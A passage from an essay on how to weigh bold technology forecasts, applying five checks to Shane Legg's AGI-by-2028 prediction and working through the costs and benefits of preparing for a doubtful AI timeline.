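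Some defenders of bold forecasts argue that such forecasts deserve extra belief because they attract the money that makes them come true. This can be correct. Suppose a company has a 40 per cent chance of meeting its date with funding and a 10 per cent chance without it. If the founder's forecast raises the chance of funding from 50 to 90 per cent, the overall chance of success rises from 25 to 37 per cent, even if the founder knows nothing that outsiders do not.

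But funding helps only if the project is short of money. Brown and Michael stress that promises can run into trouble when materials don't behave as hoped or the public is unimpressed, and the National Ignition Facility was about 12 years late despite its funding. The money is also easy to count twice. Someone who knows how much Anthropic has committed to computing power has presumably already included it in their estimate, and should not raise that estimate again because Amodei's forecasts helped attract the investment.

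### Checking a forecast

A reader who cannot judge the science can still check what a forecaster has committed to. Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence available to a layperson. He also suggests watching whether two experts who disagree can answer each other's objections. The table lists five checks based on this advice and the lessons of the earlier technologies, and shows how they apply to the 2011 forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

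| Check | What to look for | Legg's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether it concerns a component, a capability or a social effect | A capability: AI with human-level general intelligence |
| Measure | A test that outsiders could mark | No agreed test, so people may still be arguing in 2029 |
| Condition | Money, laws or anything else the date depends on | No disaster such as a nuclear war; no stated level of funding |
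| Slippage | How far the date has moved, and whether the goal changed | Almost none since about 2000 |
| Open evidence | Data and reasoning that others can examine | The growth of computing power is public, but nobody can show that it is enough |

Legg's financial interest is a weaker reason to discount his forecast than it may seem. DeepMind was a young company that needed investors in 2011, but Legg had already predicted AGI for the late 2020s in about 2000, long before the company existed. The belief probably led to the company. A date 17 years away was also unlikely to hurry investors. Legg's forecast therefore deserves a smaller discount than Musk's, whose predicted date has kept moving later.

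Legg's steady date is only modest evidence, however, because someone who ignored all new information would also have a slippage of zero. Kurzweil gave nearly the same date and influenced Legg, so the two forecasts should count as little more than one. The biggest weakness is that Legg's forecast doesn't specify how to measure AGI, so if he and a critic disagree at the end of 2028 about whether it exists, the original forecast won't settle the dispute.

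A forecast that does badly on these checks may still come true. Helion, for example, reworded its goals, which makes its record harder to score but doesn't affect how well its fusion machines work. A poor result on the checks is a reason to move less from the starting estimate in response to the forecast.

### Preparing for an unlikely date

Preparing for a forecast can be worthwhile even if the forecast is doubtful. Suppose a government, after discounting what founders say, puts a 10 per cent chance on AI taking over most AI research within two years. The change would do $50 billion of damage if the government were unprepared, and spending $1 billion on inspectors and emergency plans would halve that. The expected saving is 10 per cent of $25 billion, or $2.5 billion, and the spending would be worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent. Ministers could therefore agree on the budget even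 if they disagreed about how far to trust founders and when the change would come.

Waiting for proof makes sense only if the proof will come early enough to act on. If it takes two years to train inspectors and the first clear sign appears six months before they are needed, a government that waits for it will be 18 months late. California avoided this problem with driverless cars by writing its rules early.

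The same 10 per cent would not justify every response. Audétat's Swiss teenager, who thought school was useless, stood to lose a great deal by leaving if the robots did not arrive when forecast. Leaving school is hard to undo and would have helped little even if the forecast had been right. Inspectors, by contrast, can move to other work if AGI does not arrive.

A promoter can abuse this reasoning to justify almost any spending by naming a large enough disaster. If the possible damage were $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, the same $1 billion would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.004 per cent. A founder's date for AGI isn't evidence of how bad the damage would be or how much of it the inspectors could prevent, so the minister needs separate evidence on both.
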